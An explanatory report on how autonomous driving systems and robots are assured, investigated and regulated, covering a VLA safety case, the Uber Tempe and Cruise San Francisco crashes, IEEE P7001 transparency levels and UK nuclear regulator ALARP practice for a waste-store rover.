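Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, worked out how a developer could argue that a VLA model is safe. Their example is SimLingo, which drives with a camera, comments on what it is doing and follows instructions. Instructions create a new kind of hazard, because a passenger might tell the car to reverse when somebody is standing behind it. The argument goes from the general claim to the evidence:

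1. The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. The context states that it runs in CARLA, uses a camera, and meets vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly.
2. The team lists what SimLingo has to be able to do, such as interpret the camera image, reach its destination, comment on the driving situation and reject dangerous instructions. These functions become claims of their own.
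3. For nine situations, including changing lanes, overtaking and reversing, the team works out what a dangerous instruction could lead to. They rate how severe and how likely each hazard is and how well somebody could control it. They also record what should happen after a safe instruction, which an ordinary hazard analysis leaves out.
4. Two reusable templates turn this into more specific claims. Under one, the car rejects dangerous instructions in each situation, and under the other, it accepts safe ones.
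5. The developer keeps dividing the claims until there is concrete evidence from the system to support each of them.

The template for safe instructions prevents a developer from making the car "safe" by having it refuse every instruction. An assessor can also see from the structure which claims still lack evidence, for example if nobody has tested instructions to reverse.

A developer could complete all five steps without looking inside the model, since the claims are about what the car does. One of SimLingo's functions is to comment on the driving situation, but a good comment needn't give the real reason for the manoeuvre. Yu and colleagues leave explainability to future work. Their situations are also very broad. "Reversing" covers both an empty car park and a school entrance, and an instruction that is harmless in one could kill someone in the other. The strength of the claim about reversing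 therefore depends on how well the tests were selected. Because the safety case is set in a simulator, even completing it wouldn't justify putting the car on a street.

Guan and colleagues find the same kind of evidence across the field in their survey of research up to June 2026. Most public papers on end-to-end driving models report safety improvements on benchmarks rather than formal guarantees. Formal verification of these models is much less developed than benchmark testing. Guan and colleagues note that public research may underrepresent companies' unpublished work to validate and monitor their vehicles.

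## What accident investigators needed to know about a robot's decisions

Accident investigators have to explain one case. They don't need a guarantee about future situations, and they can spend months on the evidence, so an opaque component is less of an obstacle to them than to an assessor, as long as the robot recorded what it was doing. Two crashes of driverless cars in the United States are good tests of how much investigators can explain from such records.

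### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving software and a human supervisor at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Label for the woman | Predicted path |
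|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | switches between vehicle and unknown | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
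| 1.2 | 43 mph | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian, and the way it predicted her path was also a problem. It predicted a path from the object's earlier positions and a goal assigned to that type of object. For vehicles and bicycles in a lane, the goal was to follow the lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, which showed that the woman was moving across the road.

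The software planned to steer around the woman 1.5 seconds before impact. At 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, so the software registered an emergency, then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay, which it called "action suppression", because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the supervisor could take over, but the car did not alert the supervisor that the delay had begun. Under another rule, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

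The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what these rules cost. When the software registered the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s and was about 22.3 m from the point of impact. To stop in that distance, it would have had to brake at

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d} = \frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 22.3} \approx 8.4 \text{ m/s}^2$$

Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s², so under its rules the collision was unavoidable, although the police estimated that the car could manage about 9 m/s² on that road. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. With that limit in place, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph, so abolishing the delay alone would have achieved little. (Uber later raised the limit to 20, which would have brought the speed down to about 23 mph.)

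The supervisor was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react in time. The supervisor told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its log showed no input from her in the 19 minutes before the impact.

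The NTSB named the supervisor's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of the people supervising its cars, and noted that people are very bad at monitoring automation that rarely fails. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

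### Would anyone have found the fault beforehand?

Investigators could attribute the car's behaviour to particular rules because Uber's software had separate steps for labelling objects, predicting paths and braking. Uber then changed those rules so that the software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and braked even if that would only soften the impact. If an end-to-end policy had controlled the car, the table might have contained speeds and commands but no rule for Uber to correct.

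The records did not explain why the software labeled the woman incorrectly, or why it switched between "vehicle" and "unknown object" for more than a second. At one point the NTSB says that the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. That explains why the software predicted the wrong path for her, but hardly why it gave her the wrong label, since according to the same report it could identify pedestrians outside crosswalks and only failed to assign them the goal of crossing.

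Examining the rules before the crash would very probably have exposed their faults. Anyone who read the list of goals could have asked about people who cross outside crosswalks. Uber knew about such pedestrians because its training for supervisors covered them and supervisors reported encountering them.

Model checking could have helped too, but only with the right requirements. Dennis and colleagues' method sends a decision layer random perceptions, which would include labels that keep changing. It would have found that the one-second delay violated a requirement to brake as soon as the software predicts an imminent collision. But a requirement that the car never choose an action the software predicts is unsafe would not have caught the earlier mistakes, because the software didn't predict until the last moments that the woman would be in the car's way. Catching those mistakes would also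 have required a rule that the software predict that a moving object will keep moving, whatever its label.

Uber's test unit had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no experience in safety management. Arizona let companies test without applying for permission. The car's rules were readable, but nobody outside the company had to read them before the car went on the road. This supports Fisher and colleagues' call for legislation more than it supports relying on developers to choose readable designs.

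Uber's operating record could not replace information about how its cars made decisions. The cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Even if none of those trips had involved a death, investigators could only have concluded, with 95% confidence, that the death rate was below about one in 17,000 trips, and that rate would have depended partly on the supervisors' interventions.

The investigation also depended on Uber's cooperation. The group responsible for the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* consisted of a government investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's test unit and a technical adviser from Volvo. Uber supplied the data and a playback of the crash. Uber's data on the car's movements matched data from the Volvo's own recorders, but those recorders had no data on labels or predicted paths, so investigators could not check these the same way. There is no sign that Uber misreported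 them.

### Why the Cruise car moved again

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who ended up in the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped, then set off again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Many of the published details come from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients include both Cruise and GM, and that its report says nothing about GM's internal discussions. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines the timelines from both reports and advises readers to assume that they present Cruise as favourably as possible. These are the main events, in seconds from the taxi's impact with the woman:

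- −4.8: The software's predicted paths for the woman and the other car are consistent with a collision, but it doesn't consider collisions between other road users.
- −2.9: The other car hits her, in view of the taxi's camera.
- −2.0: The software loses track of her and afterwards detects her only intermittently.
- −0.78: She enters the taxi's lane. Braking now would avoid her completely.
- −0.25: The software sends commands to brake and steer.
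- 0: The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph. The software registers a side impact.
- +1.78: The taxi comes to a stop.
- +1.83: It starts to pull over.
- +8.8: It stops for good.

The taxi moved because its software was designed to reach a "minimal risk condition" after a collision, which here meant pulling over. That may be sensible after a light knock to the side. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent found three errors behind the decision: the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car was. The taxi pulled over because of incorrect information, as the waste-store rover does when it drives past a cut drum that its classifier has missed.

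A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them after the collision but didn't classify or track them. The taxi stopped when it did only because her body made a wheel spin, which the software treated as a problem with the car's movement. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Either better perception or a different high-level rule might have prevented the dragging. Remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the taxi should have waited for them, and suggests that criticism of Cruise's cars for blocking traffic may have influenced the design. An assessor who read the rule could have asked what would happen if the software misjudged the collision. Exponent reported no hardware or software failure, so a search for malfunctions would not have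 revealed the problem.

It is less clear why the software lost track of the woman two seconds before the impact. Koopman notes that the sensors still had information about her and the tracking wasn't good enough, but gives no deeper cause. Large parts of Exponent's report are blacked out, including the direction in which the woman was moving when the first car hit her, so outsiders can't tell whether the engineers failed to find a cause or Cruise withheld it.

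### What Cruise knew and what it told regulators

Nobody had to interpret a neural network to find out about the dragging. Remote staff saw and heard it with a slight delay. At 3:45 the next morning, an internal message stated it plainly, and more than 100 people at Cruise, including the chief executive, knew by the time the company met regulators. Koopman sets out who learned what:

| Recipient | Date | What they received |
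|---|---|---|
| San Francisco officials | 3 October | the full video, with a discussion of the dragging |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | 3 October | no disclosure of the dragging, according to the DMV |
| The federal road safety agency, NHTSA | 3 October | reportedly the full video file, but no full showing or discussion of the dragging in the meeting |
| Journalists | 3 October | a video that ended at the impact |
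| NHTSA | first two written reports | no mention of the dragging |
| NHTSA | 2 November | a third report, which mentioned it |

Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise, in early messages to some regulators, said only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, one stated reason was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at the meeting.

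Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. But the law firm criticised staff for not telling regulators about the dragging, which the company knew about, when technical problems kept regulators from seeing it on the video.

To solve this problem, regulators needed their own access to the original recordings. A readable decision layer would not have been enough, because Cruise could have left its rules and logs out of a meeting, just as it left out the dragging. Even with access, regulators may not learn why a trained network lost track of somebody, because the company itself may not know. But if they have the records, they can at least tell whether a company is withholding an explanation or doesn't have one.

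### What a robot should record

Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe a draft standard that grades a robot's transparency from 0 to 5, separately for five groups of people. Louise Dennis is one of the co-authors. For accident investigators, each level includes the ones before it:

1. A device records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident and can play them back.
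2. A log stores sensor inputs, user commands and outputs to the motors, with the date and time.
3. The log follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions.
4. It also includes the reasons for those decisions.
5. The designers supply tools that help investigators to visualise the log.

The model for recording a robot's decisions is an aircraft's flight recorder. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a similar recorder for robots in 2017 and called it an "ethical black box". Winfield and colleagues consider level 3 enough for an imaginary hospital cleaning robot, because it has only a few behaviours and doesn't learn. The waste-store rover should meet level 4, since investigators couldn't tell from an entry reading only "drive to the exit" why the rover abandoned its round.

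If the rover turned back at waypoint 7, an investigator would need at least this:

- The inputs, such as a radiation reading of 260 and the camera images. In San Francisco, the side camera's images were evidence that the woman had been in view.
- The beliefs that the software derived from them, such as "the radiation is red". Without the labels and predicted paths, investigators in Tempe would have had little to explain why the car didn't brake.
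- The options it considered, and the conditions that ruled some of them out. Uber's software had a plan to steer around the woman, which helps to explain why it registered no emergency at 1.5 seconds.
- The command it chose, the time, and what the wheels then did.
- The exact software version, including the rules and the network's weights, so that engineers can run the same program again.

These should be the entries the software actually used. Winfield and colleagues report a debate over whether a log should also contain system-generated explanations, which could introduce errors or bias.

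The recording also has to cover more than the last few seconds. The Volvo's modules stored between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the crash, whereas Uber's systems recorded the whole trip. Uber's recordings showed that the supervisor had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes earlier. Investigators also need message logs and the vehicle's configuration, but Koopman finds no mention of a methodical plan at Cruise to preserve them.

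### Traceable records and causes

*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) presents TRACE, a design for robot software that logs its decisions as it makes them. The log includes the detected objects and the sensor data behind them, the beliefs derived from those objects, the alternatives considered, and any difference between the planned and actual movement. In one example, the robot stops because it has detected a worker 1.5 m away. The log also records that it would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 m away.

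Temel measures the quality of such records in three ways. Evidence traceability is the share of the factors in a decision that the log links to a sensor reading:

$$ET = \frac{\text{factors with a documented link to a sensor reading}}{\text{all factors in the decision}}$$

Temporal continuity is the share of the period that the record covers. Decision reconstructability is the share of decisions for which the log contains the action, the alternatives and the rationale.

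In a simulated warehouse, TRACE made 500 decisions in five situations, including a worker crossing and a forklift on a collision course. It scored 98.6% for evidence traceability, 99.0% for continuity and 98.1% for reconstructability. The last figure is inconsistent with the paper's statement that 23 of the 500 records were incomplete, which would give 95.4%. Temel also chose how often the recording would fail, for example a 3% chance per object that the link to the evidence is corrupted, so the scores partly reflect those choices and can't be used to predict how well a real robot would keep its records. The scores for rival methods are estimates, because Temel didn't run them.

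No investigators took part. Reconstructability is meant to measure whether an independent engineer could work out what happened, but the calculation only checks that three entries are present. A rationale such as "collision risk 0.70" would count even if that figure was wrong.

Even with a traceability score of 100%, investigators might not know the cause of a robot's decision. Suppose the robot mistakes a pillar for a worker and stops. The log can link the stop to the label "pedestrian" and the label to a lidar scan, so the decision is fully traceable, but investigators still don't know why the network mislabelled the pillar. If the robot misses a real worker, the score may not fall, because an object that the software never detected doesn't appear among the factors. The NTSB's record of the Tempe crash likewise attributes each label to radar or lidar without explaining why the labels were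 wrong.

Storage could also be a problem. Temel estimates that 100,000 robots making ten decisions a second would produce over 30 million gigabytes in six months, before compression. The proposed solution is to keep full details for 24 hours, and after that only for decisions the system has flagged. This works for a collision, which people notice immediately. But if the waste-store rover misses a cut in a drum and somebody finds the cut three months later, the full record of that decision will probably be gone.

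To establish a cause, engineers have to change something and run the decision again. Uber did this after the Tempe crash by running the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software. It told the NTSB that the new version would have recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than four seconds before it. But that version contained many changes and also labelled her correctly, so the result doesn't show whether keeping her earlier positions would have been enough. An engineer could find out by changing the old software only to keep those positions and replaying the same data.

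## What regulators ask for before they approve an autonomous robot

Whoever approves a robot before it starts work doesn't yet know what will go wrong, unlike an engineer investigating a crash, and needs enough evidence to judge whether the risk is acceptable. The law determines who has to supply that evidence. For a rover in a British nuclear waste store, the main regulator is the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Cars, aircraft and machinery sold in the EU come under separate laws, so a design that satisfies ONR might not satisfy the authorities responsible for those.

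### Who has to prove what

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites, not robots. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may operate certain nuclear installations without a licence. Licence Condition 23 requires the licence holder to produce an adequate safety case that identifies the limits and conditions needed to keep the operation safe. ONR would therefore assess a rover as part of an operator's safety case for a particular store, and would decide whether that rover may do that job in that building.

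The operator has to show that the rover is safe, even if another company built it. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, states that the licence holder cannot delegate its responsibility for nuclear safety. If a start-up sells the rover but treats its decision rules as a trade secret, the operator is still responsible for those rules without being able to see them, even if they would be easy to understand.

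In *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), ONR warns that intellectual property can get in the way when operators ask suppliers for evidence. The report covers a seven-month project in which regulators and nuclear companies worked through possible uses of AI together. ONR also expects operators to understand how the AI products they buy can fail, but acknowledges that the nuclear sector is short of people with the necessary skills. An operator that wants readable decisions would benefit from including access to them in the purchase contract.

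ONR's inspectors also read selectively, checking samples and concentrating on the most serious risks. When a risk is low enough to count as "broadly acceptable", they don't usually press for further improvements, although the operator's legal duty stays the same. A slow rover in an empty store might well qualify, and then the operator's staff and any reviewers they bring in may be the only people who read its rules before it starts work. In Tempe, the car's rules were readable but nobody outside Uber had to read them, so an operator should be able to name the person who has read the rover's rules.

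Under the draft principles, the operator should also tell readers of the safety case if AI has substantially influenced its content or analysis.

### The "reasonably practicable" test

Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their staff and everyone else "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators usually describe this as reducing risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. This test can lead to a demand for readable software, even though the Act doesn't mention it.

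The test goes back to a 1949 judgment about a coal mine, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general regulator for safety at work, quotes in *ALARP "at a glance"*. The owner has to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave the risk as it is only if it can show that this burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. If the two are roughly equal, the owner has to take the precaution.

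ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for inspectors last updated in October 2025, boils this down to two questions. What more could the operator do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't it? The answers should mostly be reasoned arguments, but a calculation can support them. In a simple version, an operator may leave out a safety measure if

$$C > k\,(p_1 - p_2)\,H$$

Here $C$ is the cost of the measure, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of an accident without and with it, $H$ is the harm expressed in money, and $k$ is the ratio of cost to expected benefit above which the cost is grossly disproportionate. The law doesn't fix $k$. John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested up to three for risks to workers, and for risks to the public, about two when the risk is low and around ten when it is higher.

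Suppose an operator can choose between an opaque decision-maker and a readable one. It estimates that the readable one would cut the probability that the rover kills a worker during its working life from 1% to 0.5%, and it values a death at £2 million. With $k = 3$, the threshold is

$$3 \times (0.01 - 0.005) \times £2{,}000{,}000 = £30{,}000$$

The operator has to choose the readable version if it costs an extra £20,000, but could use this calculation to argue against it if it costs an extra £200,000. The numbers are invented, and 1% would be far too high a risk for a waste-store robot. If both probabilities were ten times lower, the threshold would drop to £3,000, which wouldn't pay for much verification.

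For a rover that is already very safe, the test requires transparency only if it is cheap, so the test doesn't establish that transparency is "essential", the word Fisher and colleagues used in 2022. Transparency may well be cheap for the waste-store rover, since the agent's main plans take up about 15 lines, but an operator would also have to pay people who can write and verify such a program.

The calculation omits clean-up costs, which belong on the risk side. A rover that breaks open a drum may kill nobody and still cause an expensive clean-up. Nobody has measured how much a readable decision layer reduces the probability of an accident, so the most important number in the formula is a guess. ONR doesn't accept a cost-benefit calculation as the only argument, and it holds operators to the same standard whether or not they can afford the measure. Only costs to the operator count, so a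 supplier's reluctance to reveal its software would presumably matter only if it raised the price.

### From available to expected

Operators usually start with what the regulators call relevant good practice, and rarely with a calculation. Relevant good practice means precautions that normally reduce the risk far enough in similar circumstances. The law doesn't require anyone to follow it, but ONR may ask an operator who does something else to show that the result is just as safe, and it doesn't usually accept less protection.

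Transparency can become an expected measure this way without a new law. Suppose three operators put rovers with readable decision layers into their waste stores, and ONR accepts their safety cases. A fourth operator wants to use an end-to-end policy. It can't claim that readable decisions are impossible, because three competitors have them, and it can't easily claim that they cost too much. It would have to show that its rover is at least as safe, which is harder without readable rules.

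ONR describes good practice for AI in the nuclear industry as emerging, and says it has yet to be proven through extensive use and regulatory scrutiny. Among sources of good practice, approved codes of practice carry the most weight, followed by regulators' published guidance, other written standards, and the unwritten habits of an industry. Fisher and colleagues' white paper had three co-authors from ONR, but it would probably rank with the other written standards. ONR's 2026 report doesn't include it among the AI documents it summarises, but the project behind that report was about image analysis, so the omission is weak evidence of ONR's view of decision layers.

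HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* says that following good practice may also not be enough in high-hazard situations, where one event could harm large numbers of people and the established practice doesn't fully fit. ONR likewise treats good practice as a starting point for a more detailed argument in novel cases, and an autonomous robot near radioactive waste is certainly one of these.

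### When an opaque choice could pass

An operator could most easily justify an opaque component where no readable one works, as with the image classifier. For the decision layer, the best argument would be that the opaque version hurts fewer people. ONR expects operators to consider whether a safety measure creates new risks, and if readable rules made the rover hit workers more often, the opaque version would be the better choice under ALARP.

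The operator would have to prove this, however. A large fleet's accident records might be enough for that, but one rover's wouldn't be.

ONR also expects operators to document the options they considered, including partial measures and combinations, and to begin with the safest. A combination could undermine the case for a purely opaque decision-maker. For example, the opaque network could propose the next waypoint, and a short set of written rules could veto it if the radiation is too high. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a consultancy report commissioned by ONR, mentions such an arrangement, in which a decision tree or a set of rules cross-checks a deep neural network. If the combination keeps most of the network's performance and costs little, the operator would need a good reason to leave out the rules.

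Lost productivity counts as a cost. If the readable rover needs two hours for a round and the opaque one needs 90 minutes, the operator may count the extra half-hour against the readable one. But speed matters less in a waste store than in a taxi business, and it's hard to see how the cost of a slower round could be grossly disproportionate to a real reduction in risk.

When it isn't reasonably practicable to bring an old facility up to modern standards, ONR still expects operators to look for partial improvements. By the same logic, an operator who already owns an opaque rover and can't reasonably replace its network could add a governor and a proper log.

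ONR also wants operators to compare the risks and benefits of AI with those of other options over the whole life of the system. If the operator shelves the rover because its decisions aren't transparent enough, people may have to go on inspecting the drums themselves and receive a radiation dose every time. A strict transparency requirement could fail this comparison if it meant sending people in place of a fairly safe robot.

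### What ONR has said about AI

The UK government wants regulators to apply five principles to AI. One is "appropriate transparency and explainability", and regulators largely decide what counts as appropriate. ONR (2024) explains in a policy paper how its approach fits these principles.

The 2026 project covered two kinds of application, both using classifiers that learn from labelled examples and don't change after training. Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station want to use AI to look for defects in X-ray images of welds. Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services are interested in using it on radioactive waste, for example to pick out the more radioactive items from mixed waste or to estimate how runny sludge is from a video of it falling.

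For the welds, one classifier would sort the images into "cleared" and "with defects", and another would decide which defects need action. A human specialist would review the images with actionable defects but only a sample of the cleared ones. The target is the current industry standard, which is to detect 90% of the actionable defects, shown with 95% confidence. A developer could meet it with surprisingly few examples. If the classifier finds every defect in a test with $n$ independent defects, $n$ has to satisfy

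$$0.9^n \le 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n \ge 29$$

If the classifier detects all 29 defects, the developer has met the target. The test doesn't require knowing how the classifier works, and it doesn't show that the classifier detects more than 90% of defects, so the rest of the process matters a great deal. Even 29 suitable defects may be hard to find, because good manufacturers produce few. ONR suggests considering data from other applications or artificial examples.

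The waste-sorting case depends even more on the rest of the process. The classifier detects about 80% of its target items, whereas the existing manual process, which uses careful human inspection and gamma checks, has sent nothing to the wrong place. The operators want to keep that record, so their design includes a gamma detector that doesn't use AI and verifies the radioactivity of the items the classifier has picked out. This is a sensible check for false alarms, but it can catch the one in five items that the classifier misses only if those items also pass the detector. An assessor would have to check where the missed items go, as well as examining the classifier and the detector.

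ONR found no fundamental reason these designs would be incompatible with the existing rules, but said that this isn't a formal regulatory position and that a separate team would assess any real application. The project's stated aim was to accelerate the use of AI, and it dealt with classifiers that each perform one narrow task. The finding is therefore weak evidence about how ONR would treat a robot that decides for itself where to go.

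ONR's summary of its latest commissioned research is more cautious. Researchers have so far found no suitable way to assure the safety and security of AI where its failure would have significant consequences. However, AI could be useful in many nuclear applications when combined with other technology. ONR also sees signs that a suitable overall design can make it possible to demonstrate adequate safety in some cases. This is close to Fisher and colleagues' advice to put a governor around an opaque component.

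Adelard's advice to ONR, the most relevant to autonomous robots, grades AI systems by how much they do on their own. Systems that only inform or advise people are rated low risk, those with limited control medium, and fully autonomous ones high. A second scale combines how much a failure would affect safety with how easily a monitor or a person would notice it. The operator will see the rover head for the exit for no reason, but probably nobody will notice if it misses a cut. Assuming that a missed cut has a minor effect on safety, the undetected failure would be rated medium and the detected one low.

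Adelard recommends developing assurance methods for limited control before full autonomy. For safety-critical uses, it expects that immature methods may restrict developers to models that people can understand, even if other models learn better. This is the closest ONR's recent documents come to Fisher and colleagues' position, but it is a consultant's forecast and isn't binding. Adelard also lists defining explainability for nuclear operations as research still to be done, and a regulator can hardly require explainability until it has settled on a definition. Adelard also asks whether a model's written-out reasoning really shows the rationale for its decisions.

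None of this amounts to the legal minimum standards that Fisher and colleagues want. ONR considers it an advantage that British law mostly sets goals and lets operators choose how to reach them, because detailed rules take time to mature and can't easily accommodate new technology. This argument is good for components such as classifiers, where nobody yet knows what the right rule would be, but it is less convincing for decision layers. A legal minimum could require only a record of which rule or model output led to each change of destination, and inspectors would then not have to argue for that record in every case.

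The British texts differ a lot in status:

| Text | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 | in force | risks as low as reasonably practicable |
| Licence Condition 23 | in force on licensed sites | an adequate safety case, with limits and conditions |
| ONR's ALARP guide | current guidance for inspectors | written reasons for the chosen option and for rejecting others |
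| ONR's safety assessment principles, 2026 edition | draft for consultation | a trail from claims through arguments to evidence, open to independent review |
| ONR's sandboxing report | findings, not a formal position | suitable data, test results, monitoring, and clear information for users |
| Adelard's route map | advice to ONR | understandable models for safety-critical uses, and monitors |

ONR's established approach to safety software also includes process evidence. It relies on "production excellence", roughly evidence that the developers worked to a high standard, and on independent confidence-building measures, which are checks separate from the developers' own. However, a team can follow an excellent process and still produce a neural network that nobody understands. Adelard suggests considering a more detailed structure of claims and evidence instead of ONR's established approach.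 Adelard had already concluded in its 2021 report for ONR that the regulator's principles were sound but that the guidance needed interpretation before anybody could apply it to machine learning.

### IEEE 7001 and its five audiences

ONR doesn't specify how transparent a robot has to be, so an operator may want a scale. IEEE's standard 7001, which companies can adopt voluntarily, provides one. In the 2021 draft that Winfield and colleagues describe, transparency means passing on honest information about the causes of a decision in a form that the recipient can understand. These are the draft's levels for its five audiences:

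| Audience | Lower levels | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| Users | a manual that describes how the robot behaves; an interactive simulation | answers to "why did you just do that?" and "what would you do if…?" |
| Public and bystanders | the robot makes clear that it is a machine | warnings and information about the data it collects |
| Certifiers | a specification and documents on how the developer verified and validated the robot | a simulation of the robot; source code and everything needed to repeat the checks |
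| Accident investigators | recordings of the surroundings, sensor inputs and commands | logs of high-level decisions and the reasons for them |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | certified quality management; an ethical risk assessment | ethical governance and complete audit trails |

The robot's designers choose a transparency level for each group, ideally based on an ethical risk assessment. The imaginary hospital cleaning robot, for example, reaches level 3 for certifiers, who get a description of the robot, the validation results and a simulation. It doesn't answer users' questions, because lights and sounds are enough to show what it is doing. Winfield and colleagues find it useful that a company has to explain why it did not choose a higher level.

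Compliance with the draft standard is, on its own, almost no evidence that a robot's decisions are transparent, because a robot can comply by reaching level 1 for a single group. A rover run by a completely opaque network would comply if it came with a good user manual. An operator should therefore ask what level the robot reaches for each group.

The levels for certifiers don't guarantee readable decisions either. For a system that learns, the higher levels include details of the training data and its origin. The developer of an end-to-end policy could hand over all of that and the code, and the certifier could repeat every test without finding out why the rover turns left. Winfield and colleagues ask whether something counts as transparent if people can inspect all its parts but can't understand how it behaves, and leave the question open. An opaque robot would find it harder to reach the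 level that gives investigators the reasons for high-level decisions, since its log would need to contain the real reasons.

For the waste-store rover, a sensible specification would let users ask both kinds of question. The "explainer" proposed by Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell would be one way to do this. Certifiers should get the agent's source code and the properties the team checked. Level 1 would be enough for the public, who never enter the store.

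A high transparency score isn't evidence that a robot is safe. Winfield and colleagues cite a study in which explanations made people overconfident in a model, and ONR warns that too much trust can lead to errors.

### An approval file for the rover

In ONR's project, the participants built mock safety cases around three claims: somebody has defined the requirements well enough, the system meets them at the start, and it will go on meeting them. The same claims can serve for the rover. Suppose the operator wants it to inspect drums at 12 waypoints in one store. It has a BDI agent as its decision layer, a classifier that looks for cuts, and a governor with its own lidar. A short version of the file might look like this:

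| Part | Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision layer | the rover heads for the exit whenever it believes the radiation is dangerous | the written rules; model checking; a review of the requirements by people who know the store | false or missing beliefs; a wrong requirement | stop if radiation readings stop; repeat the checks after any change to the rules or waypoints |
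| Classifier | it finds at least 90% of cuts in this store | a test with at least 29 cut drums that it has never seen | unfamiliar kinds of cut; misses that nobody notices | regular tests with known cuts; new approval after retraining |
| Governor | the rover stops before it hits anything that is standing still | proof of the stopping rule; brake tests; lidar tests with low objects | dust; a failed sensor; people walking towards the rover | a speed limit of 1 m/s; no driving in thick dust |
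| Whole rover | the rover reduces the overall risk as far as is reasonably practicable | a comparison with other ways to inspect the drums; a hazard analysis; supervised trials | hazards that nobody thought of; parts that don't work together | no people in the aisles; an operator confirms each move at first; full decision logs |

The file contains no safety claim for a person detector, because the governor stops the robot for anything solid. ONR noticed the same effect in its project, where other steps in the process made some classifiers less important to safety.

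Before approval, someone has to decide whether the rover should leave the store at a medium radiation level, as it does now, or only at a high one, as in the written requirements. The claim in the table also doesn't cover a rover without radiation readings, because it doesn't believe the radiation is dangerous. This is why one condition is that the rover must stop if the readings stop.

The classifier needs more conditions because its evidence is weaker. The test with 29 cut drums also has a loophole. A classifier that finds just under 90% of cuts still has a chance of about 1 in 21 of finding all 29 by luck. If the developer retrains it ten times, doesn't improve it, and tests each version on new drums, the probability that at least one of them passes is

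$$1 - (1 - 0.9^{29})^{10} \approx 38\%$$

The developer should therefore have to report the versions that failed. It should also use new drums each time. Otherwise the team may choose whichever version happens to suit the old drums.

After approval, the operator has to find out whether the classifier still works. Placing empty drums with known cuts along the rover's route would be more efficient than rechecking some of the drums it has reported as undamaged. Suppose that ten of 1,000 inspections involve a cut and the classifier finds nine of them. If staff recheck 100 of the drums reported as undamaged, they have only about a 10% chance of finding the missed one. If the rover passes a test drum without a warning, the operator knows immediately that something is wrong, without a search of the whole store. The test drums should vary, because a classifier may keep detecting the same three cuts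 for years and miss a new kind.

Somebody also has to set the classifier's threshold for reporting a cut. If it reports every dark line, it will miss fewer cuts but produce more false alarms. ONR describes this as a trade-off between efficiency and safety, but in a waste store, false alarms can affect safety too. If the rover wrongly reports 5% of 1,000 drums and a worker has to check each of those in person, that means 50 unnecessary trips into a radioactive area. Checking with a remote camera first would avoid most of them.

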